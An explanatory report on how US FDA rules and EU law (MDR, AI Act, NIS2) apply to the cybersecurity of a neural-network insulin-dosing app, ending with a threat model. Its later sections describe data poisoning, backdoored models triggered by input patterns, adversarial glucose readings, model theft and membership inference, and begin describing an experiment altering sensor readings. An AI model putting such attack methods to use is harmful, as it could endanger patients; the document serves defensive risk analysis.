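| Test reports | Results of attacks by testers, malformed inputs and code analysis, with the testers' degree of independence |
| Metrics | Share of vulnerabilities patched, time to produce a patch, time until devices have it |
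| Labeling | How patients get genuine updates, and when support will end |
| Management plan | How the company will find, fix and announce vulnerabilities after sale |

Engineers usually assess safety by estimating how often a part will fail, but the FDA considers it impossible to calculate the likelihood of an attack from past incidents. For the risk assessment, it recommends judging exploitability instead, meaning how feasible it would be to take advantage of a weakness. Doctors had the same difficulty estimating the likelihood of an attack when considering Abbott's pacemaker update in 2017.

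The assessment of anomalies follows the same logic and is especially useful for a neural network. Suppose testing finds an unusual sequence of readings that makes the network propose far too much insulin. A safety analysis might accept the risk if the sequence almost never occurs in real patients, but an attacker who knows the sequence could reproduce it every five minutes.

The architecture view on harm to multiple patients deserves the most work. The FDA intends it to cover incidents such as all the bedside monitors on a network restarting at once. The example maker sends identical weights to every user, so one bad release could affect all of them on the same day.

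The FDA asks for a view of the update path that shows the whole route by which an update reaches the device, and gives the example of software traveling from a company server to a pacemaker programmer in a clinic. For conventional firmware, that route covers most of what could go wrong after the engineers finish their work. With retrained weights, someone could also interfere earlier, while the server is gathering training records, so a maker could easily draw a complete delivery route that leaves out the training data. The FDA separately wants the threat model to include risks from the supply chain and from manufacturing, and the training process fits there.

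An appendix recommends specific technical controls, and some apply directly to the insulin app:

- The FDA singles out the link between a glucose monitor and an automated insulin pump as a place where verifying the origin of data is especially important.
- It warns that cryptographic checks can establish that data are unaltered but cannot establish that they are valid. It recommends checking, where appropriate, that values fall within safe limits.
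- Devices should not accept older software versions unless safety makes it absolutely necessary, because old versions may contain known flaws. A maker may need to do this if a retrained model performs badly, so it should prepare a signed authorization for going back to the previous weights.
- Security patches should be able to go out independently of regular feature updates.

The FDA also recommends repeating security tests after release, such as once a year. In a year, the example maker would replace the model four times. Annual testing may be enough for the app's Bluetooth code, but it would leave most versions of the model without their own security test.

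### Are weights software?

The three duties apply to software, but the weights file contains only numbers. The FDA bases its understanding of software partly on definitions from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One of these covers "computer programs and data stored in hardware", typically in read-only memory. Weights are data, and the phone stores them in hardware, so on a literal reading they are software.

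There are reasons for doubt. The FDA quotes the definition in a footnote about programmable logic, which is hardware that must be programmed before it can do anything, and the footnote does not mention AI. A phone can also overwrite its storage, unlike the read-only memory that NIST gives as the typical case. The guidance also covers code integrity and data integrity under separate headings. The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) defines a model as a "mathematical construct" that a software function implements, which again suggests that the model and the software are different things.

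For most purposes, the maker does not need to decide whether the weights count as software or data. The app's ordinary code already makes it a cyber device. The FDA recommends that devices check that software and configuration data are authentic before using them, and that makers protect any data on which safety depends. Those recommendations cover the weights either way.

Whether a learned controller's weights count as software affects two of the statutory duties. If they don't, a maker could leave them out of the software bill of materials. It could also argue that replacing them is not a patch, since the FDA describes a patch as a change to the device's code.

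The better-supported reading is that weights the maker releases are software, because the only definition the FDA quotes includes stored data. Treating them as software requires only an extra entry in the component list and a signature check that the device needs anyway. Otherwise, two of the main duties would not cover the part of the product that determines the dose. The argument is weaker for parameters that a phone adjusts automatically during use, as in DBLG2's self-learning module, because the maker did not release the adjusted values.

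### Binding rules for insulin controllers

The example device must also meet the special controls in 21 CFR 862.1356 because it is an interoperable glycemic controller. Special controls are binding requirements for one type of device. Four of the controls in this regulation bear on security, and they affect a learned controller in different ways.

Secure pairing works the same way with a neural network as with any other controller. It shows which sensor sent a reading, but not whether the reading is correct.

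**Safe operation when data are out of bounds.** If the permitted glucose range were 40 to 400 mg/dL, the controller would have to operate safely when it received a reading of 900. This control would not catch a false reading of 250 from a patient whose real level is 90, because 250 is within the range.

**Records of commands and confirmations.** If the model changes every quarter, an investigator would also need to know which weights produced each command. Adding the model's version number to every record would be an easy way to show this.

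A company could not sell a new controller of this type if, like the old MiniMed pumps, it had no update mechanism that could deliver an adequate fix.

None of these four controls deals with training data, and that gap might affect the route to market. In the 2025 draft, the FDA writes that a device with AI can be substantially equivalent to one without it if it has the same intended use, raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness, and meets the other legal tests. The maker would argue that its network does the same job as the predictive controllers already on the market. If the FDA decided that a retrained neural network raised different questions, the maker would need another route, probably De Novo, and the agency could then write new special controls for this type of device.

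### The draft guidance on AI and the AAMI report

The FDA published the draft on January 7, 2025, and had not finalized it as of October 2026. It covers the whole life of an AI-enabled device and has a section on cybersecurity. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalizing it is one of the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that ends in September 2027. A maker preparing a submission should check for a final version, which may differ. The draft refers throughout to the 2023 edition of the general cybersecurity guidance, which the FDA has since replaced twice.

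The draft lists seven kinds of AI risk that a cyberattack could cause or worsen, among them data poisoning, in which someone puts false or altered records into the training data. For the submission, the FDA proposes that makers should:

- add whatever is specific to AI to the threat model, risk assessment and labeling
- explain why the security tests suit the model, with malformed-input and penetration testing as a minimum
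- provide at least one security diagram that covers the AI functions
- describe how they prevent data leaks, including access controls, encryption and the removal of identifying details

It also suggests controls, some more useful than others for an insulin controller. With cryptographic hashes, a maker can detect changes to a training record after receiving it, but not whether the record was already false when the phone sent it. Adversarial training uses deliberately misleading inputs to train the model. This may make the model harder to fool but can also reduce its accuracy, and the FDA wants makers to explain how they handle this trade-off. Watermarking appears among the defenses against forged data, but its purpose is to prove who owns a model, and it would not keep false glucose readings out of the training set. Secure multi-party computation lets several organizations train a model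 without showing each other their data. This protects privacy but could make false records harder to spot because no single organization can inspect them all.

The second AI-specific document is AAMI CR515:2025, a report on machine learning and cybersecurity from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation. Hogan Lovells describes it as a supplement to AAMI's general standard for managing security risk in medical devices. The report lists 15 types of threat across a model's life, from poisoned training data to compromised software libraries. The FDA has recognized the report, so a maker can expect reviewers to know it, but its use is voluntary.

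Neither document is binding, but both seem to influence what reviewers ask. Lawyers at Hogan Lovells report a "dramatic increase" in AI-specific cybersecurity questions since the documents appeared, on subjects such as control of training data, poisoning and access to personal information. They give no figures, their clients may not be typical, and a law firm benefits when companies worry about regulators. But they see correspondence with the FDA that the public does not, and the questions they describe closely match the draft. The example maker would be wise to answer these questions in its first submission.

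The draft also covers monitoring a model's performance after sale. For a 510(k), the FDA generally does not require a monitoring plan unless the special controls for that device type include one. It may make a plan a special control after a De Novo review, or a condition of approval for a PMA. The draft recommends that the plan look for changes in patients, user behavior and incoming data, including missing values and duplicate records. Such monitoring could detect some attacks as well as ordinary decline, because worse glucose control may be the first sign of either a poisoned model or an outdated one.

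### The 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

On August 18, 2026, the FDA released a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. On its page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency stresses that the paper is not draft or final guidance and does not communicate what the FDA expects in future submissions. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists the subjects of the paper's 26 questions. They include risk, evaluation before sale, monitoring after sale and the large general-purpose "foundation" models on which other companies build, but cybersecurity does not have its own category.

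An insulin controller probably falls outside the paper's subject. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the FDA's definition of generative AI, which covers models that imitate the structure of their input data to create synthetic content such as images, audio or text. A network that outputs a pump rate does not create such content. When MedTech Dive reported on the paper, it said no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

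Some ideas in the FDA's discussion paper on generative AI could still matter for learned controllers if the agency later applied them more widely. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the agency asks how a device maker could detect and respond to another company's updates to the foundation model in its product. A maker that licensed its glucose-prediction network from a supplier would have the same problem.

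The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for strong monitoring afterwards. This approach would suit a maker that retrains its model every quarter, since no premarket study can cover weights that do not exist yet. It would also make the monitoring data a more attractive target for attackers. In the example device, the records that phones upload for retraining are also the obvious source of monitoring data. Someone who falsified them could both corrupt the next model and make its results look normal. A maker relying on monitoring would need some evidence from another source, such as laboratory blood tests from a sample of patients.

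Any such change is likely to be slow. The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists. Covington notes that the main guidance documents took years to appear after the agency's first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019. In the meantime, the FDA made policy through individual decisions and authorized its first predetermined change control plans in 2020, before Congress had written them into law.

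## Meeting the EU requirements for the same device

The European Union has no equivalent of section 524B. A company that wants to sell the insulin app there must mainly meet the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since May 2021 and treats security as one part of safety. From August 2028 the app will probably also have to meet the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. EU law is vaguer than the US rules about component lists and patches but more explicit about attacks on a trained model.

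### The app's class and the notified body

The MDR sorts devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, and two of its classification rules point to class III for the insulin app. Rule 22 covers treatment devices with a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how they manage the patient, and it lists closed-loop systems as an example. Rule 11 puts software whose information guides treatment decisions in class III if those decisions could cause death or irreversible harm.

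The maker could dispute both. The app contains neither a sensor nor a pump, so its diagnostic function is arguably not built into a treatment device. Rule 11 covers software that provides information for decisions, whereas the app sends commands to a machine. But software that drives a device takes that device's class, which for an insulin pump is normally IIb. When several rules fit, the strictest one applies. Class IIb would make the review somewhat lighter, but the maker would still need a notified body and have to comply with the security clauses and the AI Act, so it may as well plan for class III.

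The MDR puts all powered implants, including pacemakers, in class III. If a model on a server classifies the pacemaker's recordings for a medical purpose, that software falls under Rule 11, and its class depends on the harm a wrong result could do.

In the EU, a notified body certifies these devices, rather than an agency like the FDA. Notified bodies are organizations that national authorities designate to assess whether devices meet the law, and the maker chooses and pays one. For a class III device, the notified body audits the company's quality system and examines the technical documentation, including the security evidence. The certificate lasts up to five years, and the notified body audits the company again at least once a year. It must also approve some later changes to the device, so a maker that retrains its model every quarter may need approval for some of those updates. Because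 notified bodies work separately, two of them may ask different security questions about the same app.

### The security clauses in Annex I

Annex I of the MDR contains the general safety and performance requirements, which bind devices of every class. The word "cybersecurity" does not appear in them. Four clauses do most of the work:

- **Clause 17.2:** The maker must develop software according to the state of the art, taking into account the development life cycle, risk management "including information security", and verification and validation.
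- **Clause 17.4:** The maker must set out the minimum hardware, network characteristics and IT security measures that the software needs to run as intended, including protection against unauthorized access.
- **Clause 18.8:** The device must protect, as far as possible, against unauthorized access that could keep it from working as intended.
- **Clause 23.4(ab):** The instructions for use must state the minimum requirements from clause 17.4.

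For the insulin app, clause 17.4 could mean naming the oldest phone operating system the app supports, requiring a screen lock, and blocking the app on phones whose owners have removed the built-in protections. A hospital's IT department can follow a longer list of requirements, but a patient at home can hardly judge whether a hotel's Wi-Fi is safe. The maker should therefore design the app for hostile networks and require only things that patients control, such as installing phone updates.

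The old MiniMed pumps, which accepted commands from unauthorized people, would plainly breach clause 18.8. The clause is harder to apply to false training records, because a patient who uploads invented meals through a valid account has authorized access. Someone who borrows the patient's unlocked phone also appears authorized to the server.

Clause 17.2 is the better basis for protecting a learned controller. Training is part of how the maker develops the software, so on a reasonable reading the risk management has to cover the training server and its data. Because the clause refers to the state of the art, the expected defenses also grow as researchers learn more. However, the clause doesn't list specific attacks or tests, so the maker and the notified body have to agree on what the state of the art is for a neural network that doses insulin.

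### What MDCG 2019-16 adds

The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), in which the national authorities meet, published its security guidance, MDCG 2019-16, in December 2019 and revised it in July 2020. *Cybersecurity of AI medical devices* (Biasin, Kamenjašević and Ludvigsen, 2022) describes the guidance as a non-binding but comprehensive overview of what makers must do to meet the MDR's security provisions. In practice, makers can't easily ignore it, because the MDR requires notified bodies to take guidance into consideration.

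The guidance supplies much of the detail that clause 17.2 omits. Makers should design for security from the start and use several layers of defense. They should test the device with malformed inputs, vulnerability scans and penetration tests. After sale, they should keep collecting information about incidents, new threats and flaws, including those in other companies' components, and manage security updates for as long as they support the device.

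It also asks makers to assess security and safety risks together, because too much security can harm patients as well as too little. For example, an implant with overly strict access controls can lock out an emergency team.

An annex to the guidance describes attacks and their possible consequences for patients. Biasin and colleagues expect many of these to apply directly to devices with AI. But the guidance is older than the AI Act and has no procedure for checking training records or comparing the security of successive sets of weights.

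### When the AI Act makes the app high-risk

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that product needs a third-party assessment before sale. The insulin app is high-risk because it is a medical device in its own right, the MDR is listed in Annex I, and devices in class IIa or above need assessment by a notified body.

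The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. One change narrows the term "safety component" to exclude AI that only adds convenience or improves performance, unless its failure would endanger health. This could help the maker of a pump with an AI feature for reordering supplies, but not the example maker, whose app is the product itself.

It is less clear whether the Act covers today's commercial insulin controllers. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. That clearly includes a neural network, but model predictive control is a borderline case. The Omnibus adds a list of AI types for designating notified bodies, and one entry covers systems "based on search and optimisation", which fairly describes how such a controller picks a dose. But the Commission's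 2025 guidelines on the definition exclude some systems that only apply established optimization methods. A company with a conventional controller would need to make its own argument about whether the definition covers it.

### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain that level throughout its life. It sets no numerical thresholds. In the instructions for use, the maker must state the system's accuracy level and how it was measured.

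Under the Act, robustness means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that come from people or other systems. It can be achieved through measures such as backup and fail-safe plans. An obvious fail-safe for the insulin app is to let the pump return to a preprogrammed basal pattern when sensor readings stop, as DBLG2's pump does.

Another clause requires makers of systems that continue to learn after sale to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. The example model is locked between releases, so the clause may not apply to it directly. The risk remains, however, because each quarter's training records come from patients dosed by the previous model.

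On cybersecurity, the system must resist attempts by unauthorized people to change its use, outputs or performance. The Act then names weaknesses specific to AI. Where appropriate, the maker needs measures against:

- data poisoning, such as false glucose records sent to the server
- manipulation of pre-trained components (model poisoning), such as a glucose-prediction network bought from a supplier who has been hacked
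- inputs designed to make the model fail, such as a series of plausible but false sensor readings
- attacks on confidentiality, for example to recover patients' records from the model
- flaws in the model

The measures have to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" these attacks. A filter on incoming records would cover only prevention and detection. To respond to a poisoning attack, the example maker would also need to know which releases had used the false records, and be able to withdraw those releases and train a clean replacement.

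Articles 10 and 25 support this one. Article 10 requires the maker to account for how it collected its training data and where the data came from. Article 25, as the Omnibus amends it, requires a written agreement between the maker and any supplier of an AI model, tool or component. The agreement must set out the information and technical access the maker needs to comply. Free and open-source components are mostly exempt, and violations can lead to a fine. If the example maker licensed its network, it could use the agreement to secure access to the supplier's training records and prompt notice of security flaws.

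The FDA's 2025 draft recommends measures against similar attacks. EU law will require such measures, but the phrase "where appropriate" leaves room for argument, and the technical standards that would specify them are late. Legislators cited this delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

### One set of documents for two laws

A maker covered by both laws can combine some of the work. In June 2025 the coordination group and its AI Act counterpart, the AI Board, jointly issued a set of questions and answers, published as the European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025). According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a commentary on the document, most AI devices that need a notified body are high-risk under the AI Act, but this does not change their MDR class. Makers can build the AI Act's controls into their existing quality system, technical documentation, assessment and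 monitoring after sale, provided they still meet both sets of requirements in full.

For the insulin app, this could mean a single risk file that lists poisoned training data as a cause of overdose, alongside a blocked infusion tube. The same monitoring could also help meet both laws, since an unexplained rise in episodes of low blood sugar might point to a medical problem or an attack. A combined file saves paperwork, but the maker still has to do the extra work on the model.

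The document also covers changes that a maker plans in advance (Al-Faruque, 2025, *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI products*). The document appeared a year before the Omnibus, so a maker should not rely on it for dates.

### Where the dates stand in December 2026

The high-risk rules will apply to medical devices from August 2, 2028, a year later than the original Act provided. The Omnibus entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to a law firm's summary, Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules will apply earlier, from December 2, 2027, to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education.

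| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| August 1, 2027 | Commission guidelines on meeting the AI Act and a product law together |
| August 2, 2027 | Commission acts that may switch off AI Act duties where a product law protects people equally well |
| September 2, 2027 | Guidance and a template for the plan to monitor AI systems after sale |
| January 27, 2028 | Last day for notified bodies under product laws such as the MDR to apply for designation under the AI Act |
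| August 2, 2028 | High-risk rules apply to medical devices |

The acts due in August 2027 could matter most for security. The Commission may limit any of Articles 9 to 15, but only if the product law offers equivalent or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. It could make a good case for limiting the risk management requirements, because the MDR covers risk management at length. It would struggle to justify limiting the part of Article 15 on poisoning, because the MDR does not mention training data.

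A maker that lawfully sells the first unit of a model before the rules apply can keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A learned controller launched in July 2028 could therefore stay outside Article 15 for years, depending on whether retraining counts as a significant change. A thorough security redesign might count as one and bring the device under the whole AI Act, so a maker might prefer a series of small fixes.

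### The proposed revision of the MDR

On December 16, 2025, the Commission proposed a broad simplification of the MDR. The law firm Osborne Clarke reports that the proposal would explicitly include cybersecurity in the general safety and performance requirements. Makers would also have to report severe incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities to national incident response teams and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

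The third part concerns the AI Act. The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025) would also amend the list of product laws in the Act's Annex I, moving the MDR from Section A to Section B. The Act's high-risk rules apply directly to products under Section A, but only a handful of its articles apply to products under Section B, and Article 15 is not among them.

Parliament tried to make the same move sooner, voting for it by a large majority on March 26, 2026, during work on the Omnibus, according to Medical Device Network. The final text moved only machinery. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced* called the result a "partial compromise" for medical devices, which stayed in Section A but may benefit from the acts due in 2027.

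As of early December 2026, the revision is still a proposal. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026), a Spanish news report from November 25, said Parliament would vote on it in December. Parliament and the governments in the Council must then agree on a text. Until they do, the maker should plan for Article 15 to apply in August 2028.

The move to Section B would not necessarily weaken security. When legislators moved machinery there, they required the Commission to add matching AI requirements to the machinery law, to apply by August 2028. If the MDR included a similar duty, the insulin app would face much the same requirements through that law. Otherwise, its maker would have to meet the new general clause on cybersecurity, which might not cover training data.

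### Should both laws apply to one device?

Supporters of keeping both laws can point to gaps in the MDR. The Omnibus's recitals list risks specific to AI, including unpredictable behavior and vulnerability to attack, and describe the AI Act as adding to the product laws without duplicating them. This is accurate for poisoning, at least. Biasin and colleagues thought that tighter rules would probably reduce risk for patients, and stressed the difference between putting cybersecurity in a law and delegating it to guidance. They also noted that an attack on a model can do damage at scale, unlike an attack on a single device. They were writing about a draft of the Act, and there are still no outcomes to measure because Article 15 does not apply to medical devices until 2028.

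Notified bodies will have to apply for designation for particular kinds of AI, with separate codes for models that process structured data, signals, text or images. An organization that knows pumps well but has never examined a neural network will probably find it harder to approve one.

Critics mostly object to the burden. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus gave companies more time without fixing this. RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy* reports that speakers at a conference in Barcelona also called for a more streamlined framework for AI in healthcare products. The industry association MedTech Europe (2026) calls the Commission's approach to AI in the MDR revision "a welcome direction", though it wants improvements. Device companies would save money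 under a single law, which is a reason to check their claims about safety, but the burden is real. Both laws require risk management, testing and monitoring, and reconciling two sets of documents takes engineers' time away from testing the model. A fix that changes the model's weights might also need checking against both laws before it reaches patients.

Speaking to Medical Device Network, an expert named Gilbert welcomed the idea of linking the requirements within the MDR but expected a "disorderly transition" before any benefit arrived.

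For patients, the content of Article 15 matters more than which law contains it. The argument for two laws is strong only while the MDR lacks Article 15's list of attacks. If legislators copied that list into Annex I of the MDR, one assessment by a notified body with the right expertise could cover everything the two laws now require on security.

### The Cyber Resilience Act and NIS2

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act explicitly requires makers of most products with digital elements, from routers to fitness trackers, to draw up an SBOM, follow a coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy and provide security updates during a support period. Its reporting duties began on September 11, 2026, and most of its other duties apply from December 11, 2027.

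The Cyber Resilience Act does not apply to products that the MDR covers, on the grounds that the MDR already deals with their security. As a result, the maker of an insulin-dosing app will not have the clear legal duty to produce an SBOM that the maker of a fitness tracker will have. The Act still helps the app's maker indirectly, because it covers phones and many of the software components sold to device makers.

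Under the Omnibus, a high-risk AI system that satisfies the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. This applies only to products within that act's scope. The insulin app is excluded, so its maker has to show compliance with Article 15 directly.

The NIS2 Directive applies to organizations rather than products. It lists medical device manufacturing as a critical sector and generally covers companies of medium size and above, which usually means at least 50 employees. These companies must manage risks to their networks and information systems, which includes securing their supply chains and handling and disclosing vulnerabilities. They must also report significant incidents. Each EU country implements the directive through its own law, so the details vary.

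NIS2 is useful for learned controllers mainly because it covers the company's servers. It would apply to a break-in at the training server even if no device had yet received a bad model. A startup with 20 employees would usually be exempt, although its model could be setting doses for as many patients as a larger company's.

### US and EU duties side by side

The table shows the duties of the insulin app's maker. The last row is there because it reverses the pattern of the others.

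| Duty | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Component list | **Explicit in law:** SBOM under section 524B | **Guidance only:** makers should track flaws in third-party components; the MDR requires no SBOM |
| Disclosure process | **Explicit in law:** part of the plan under section 524B | **Absent from the MDR;** NIS2 requires larger makers to handle and disclose vulnerabilities in their own systems |
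| Patches | **Explicit in law:** on a regular cycle, and as soon as possible for critical flaws | **Guidance only:** security updates; the MDR requires corrective action if a device does not conform |
| Protection against data poisoning | **Guidance only:** FDA draft of 2025 | **Explicit in law** from August 2028, where appropriate: AI Act, Article 15 |

US and EU patch requirements differ for moderate flaws. Suppose a researcher finds that someone near the patient could read glucose values from the app's Bluetooth link but could not change a dose. In the US, the maker must fix the flaw within its regular cycle if the risk is unacceptable. In the EU, the maker could argue that the app still meets Annex I and needs no corrective action, and the notified body could cite only general clauses and guidance to dispute this.

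A company selling in both markets can avoid most of these arguments by following the stricter rule in each row. The SBOM and disclosure process it prepares for the FDA will also serve as evidence for the notified body under clause 17.2. Its work on poisoning for Article 15 will answer many of the questions FDA reviewers already ask.

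## Modelling the threats to a learned controller

A threat model describes how an attacker could misuse a system, what harm would follow and what would prevent it. The FDA recommends including one in the premarket submission, and a maker preparing for Article 15 of the AI Act will need much the same analysis. Most of the work for the insulin app is the same as for any connected pump, but the learned controller adds new things to protect, mainly the training records and the weights.

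### Building the threat model

The FDA lets makers choose their threat-modelling method but wants them to justify the choice. Makers usually start by drawing a diagram of every device, server and connection in the system, including those that other companies run. They then mark the trust boundaries, where data pass between parts trusted to different degrees.

Next come the assumptions. The FDA's own example is a network whose attacker can alter, drop and replay messages. For the insulin app, the maker should add at least three more:

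- An attacker can install the app and study the weights file on their own phone.
- Any patient with an account can upload records to the training server.
- The maker can't change the firmware of the sensor or the pump.

At each boundary, the maker asks what could go wrong. STRIDE, a method from Microsoft, lists six kinds of threat to consider: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. On the link between sensor and phone, for example, an attacker might imitate the sensor, change a reading or jam the signal. Elnawawy and colleagues point out that every way of changing a reading counts as "tampering" in STRIDE, whether the attacker hacked the glucose meter or intercepted its radio signal. The maker has to separate these cases because they need different security controls.

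The threat model should also cover disposal, which is easy to forget with a phone app. A patient who sells an old phone may leave behind the keys that pair it with the pump and an account that can still upload training records.

Mitra and colleagues work in the opposite direction, using STPA-Sec. The analyst starts from a harm, identifies the command that could cause it, and traces back through the control loop to everything that could trigger that command. For d-Nav, which recommends insulin doses, they chose low blood sugar as the harm and excess insulin as the command. They gave a language model a description of the system and a known flaw in a Wi-Fi router, and it produced a nine-step path from the patient's home network to a wrong dose.

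The attack path runs through a router that the dosing company neither makes nor chooses, so a review limited to the company's own components could miss it. But the researchers didn't carry out the attack. Their tool also doesn't account for the safeguards in place when it generates attack steps, so an engineer has to discard the steps that would fail.

### Adding the model to it

Espinosa's *AAMI CR515:2025*, a guide from a company that sells threat modeling to device makers, recommends that a maker extend this threat model to cover the learned controller instead of writing a second one. Two documents tend to become inconsistent, and reviewers notice. The extended threat model adds the training and test records, the training code, any network bought from a supplier, the weights and the library that runs them on the phone.

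Five types of attack cover most of the threats to these parts. The table matches them with the names in the FDA's 2025 draft and in CR515, the AAMI report on machine learning and cybersecurity.

| Attack | Meaning for the insulin app | FDA draft | CR515 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | False or altered training records change what the model learns | Data poisoning | Data and model poisoning |
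| Manipulated inputs | Altered readings make an unaltered model propose a harmful dose | Model evasion | Adversarial evasion |
| Model theft | Someone copies the weights, or builds an imitation from the model's answers | Model stealing | Model extraction |
| Extraction of training data | Someone uses the model to learn about patients whose records trained it | Model inversion, data leakage | Model inversion, membership inference |
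| Supply-chain compromise | A purchased network or software library arrives already tampered with | No separate entry | AI supply chain attacks |

The draft's three remaining entries are overfitting, bias and performance drift. An overfitted model matches its training records so closely that it does badly on new patients. A biased model does worse for some groups, and a drifting model gets worse as patients or their data change. The FDA describes how an attacker could cause each one, but all three also arise by accident, so they fit best in a threat model as possible results of poisoning or manipulated inputs.

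The report that AAMI sells lists all 15 threat types, but the public summaries by Hogan Lovells and Espinosa name only the main groups. One of these groups, attacks on output integrity, doesn't fit the table because the attacker changes the model's answer after the model has calculated it. For the app, that would mean changing a dose command on its way to the pump, which is a familiar problem with a known solution. ANSI's *AAMI CR515:2025* explains that the report covers only threats that are unique to machine learning or affect it differently, so it can't replace an ordinary threat model.

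Model theft and extraction of training data don't directly change anyone's dose. The main harm from extraction is to privacy. Membership inference means working out whether a particular person's record was in the training set. Since everyone in this training set has type 1 diabetes, confirming that a person's record was in it reveals their diagnosis.

Theft of the weights can lead to physical harm later, because an attacker with a copy can try millions of input sequences on a computer and keep the most dangerous ones. Encrypting the weights file makes copying harder but can't rule it out, because the phone has to decrypt the file to use it. The maker should therefore make sure that patients are safe even if attackers know the model.

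### From the sensor to the pump

| Where | Threat | Harm to the patient | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A fault or physical interference produces a wrong reading | Overdose if the reading is too high, too little insulin if it is too low | Plausibility checks; a finger-prick test when a reading looks wrong |
| Link from sensor to phone | Someone alters, replays or blocks readings | The same, or loss of automated dosing | Message authentication; fallback to the basal pattern |
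| Phone | Malware changes readings, meal entries or weights | Overdose or too little insulin | Integrity checks when the app starts; dose limits outside the model |
| Training server | False uploads, or an intruder who edits stored records | A harmful model for every patient | Record of where data came from; screening; tests before release |
| Supplier | A tampered network or library | A hidden fault in every release | Signed files, fixed versions, the maker's own tests |
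| Update server | Someone substitutes weights or sends out an old version | Wrong doses for many patients | Signature and version checks on the phone |
| Link from phone to pump | Someone forges or changes a dose command | Overdose or a missed dose | Message authentication; limits in the pump |

The phone is the weakest point on this route, because the maker controls neither the hardware nor the other apps on it. The phone also decrypts the sensor's message, so malware that can alter the app's memory could change a reading after every check on the radio link had succeeded.

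Elnawawy and colleagues consider attacking inputs easier than attacking training because it takes less false data. But an attack on the training server reaches every user, so it belongs in the FDA's multi-patient harm view.

A poisoned model can also contain a backdoor, which makes it behave normally until a particular pattern appears in its inputs. Average accuracy on ordinary test records would not reveal the backdoor, because those records are unlikely to contain the pattern. Espinosa writes that bad training data in medical devices comes far more often from a careless data process, such as a clinic's export format changing without notice, than from a deliberate attacker. The guide gives no figures for this, but screening incoming records would help against both causes.

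The update server needs the least new analysis. When the phone checks each update's signature and version, an intruder on the server can delay an update but can't install altered weights.

### What an authenticated sensor link stops

Authentication lets the phone confirm that a reading came from the right sensor and that nobody changed it on the way. During pairing, the two devices agree on a secret key. With each reading, the sensor sends a counter and a short code computed from the key, the reading and the counter. The phone repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ or the counter has not gone up, so an attacker can't forge a reading or replay an old one.

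Bluetooth has security features, but researchers have found flaws in them. The FDA therefore recommends that makers assess whether they need further protection that would still work if someone broke Bluetooth's security. The app's maker can't add this protection alone, because the sensor has to compute the code. The maker must either reach an agreement with the sensor company or choose sensors that already provide the protection.

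Even perfect authentication leaves several threats in place. It can't prevent jamming, although the phone will detect that readings have stopped. It doesn't protect against malware on the phone or a hacked sensor that still holds the correct key. It also doesn't prevent poisoning through a valid account, theft of the model or tampering with a software library, since none of these involves the sensor link.

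The hardest case is a wrong reading that comes from the real sensor. A patient who sleeps on the sensor can press fluid out of the tissue around it, which makes the reading too low, and the controller then withholds insulin that the patient needs. Paracetamol makes some sensors read too high, which could lead to an insulin overdose. Elnawawy and colleagues add electromagnetic interference, which can distort a measurement before the sensor sends it. In each case the phone accepts the wrong reading because the sensor's signature is valid.

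Software faults can have the same effect. Mitra and colleagues list a recall of 126,271 units of the Dario glucose monitoring system, whose Android app could record a single reading twice. If a controller received such a duplicate, it might calculate that glucose had stopped changing when it was falling.

Bad data are common. Mitra and colleagues found more than 1,460 adverse event reports for machine-learning devices from 2015 to 2024, about 7.8% of them involving injuries. Around 61% of the reported problems concerned poor or inaccurate data or missed findings. The most frequent problem by far was a poor-quality image, so the figures apply more to radiology than to insulin dosing. The reports don't establish that a model caused the problems, but they do suggest that a maker should design its input checks for faults as much as for attackers.

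### Experiments with altered glucose readings

Elnawawy and colleagues ran the main published test on an insulin-related model. They wanted to attack DreaMed Advisor Pro, but its method is confidential, so they instead used a published neural network that predicts glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead. Their data came from six people with type 1 diabetes and were recorded about every five minutes for eight weeks. Each person contributed roughly 10,000 samples for training and 2,500 for testing. They tested a personal model for each patient and one model trained on all six.

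The imagined attacker could change sensor readings on the Bluetooth link and could read, but not change, the dose and meal records on the phone. The attacker did not know the network's weights. A general-purpose tool for testing models searched for altered readings that would make the network predict high glucose when the patient's level was normal or low. The altered values had to be physiologically possible, between 125 and 499 mg/dL for a fasting patient and between 180 and 499 mg/dL after a meal.

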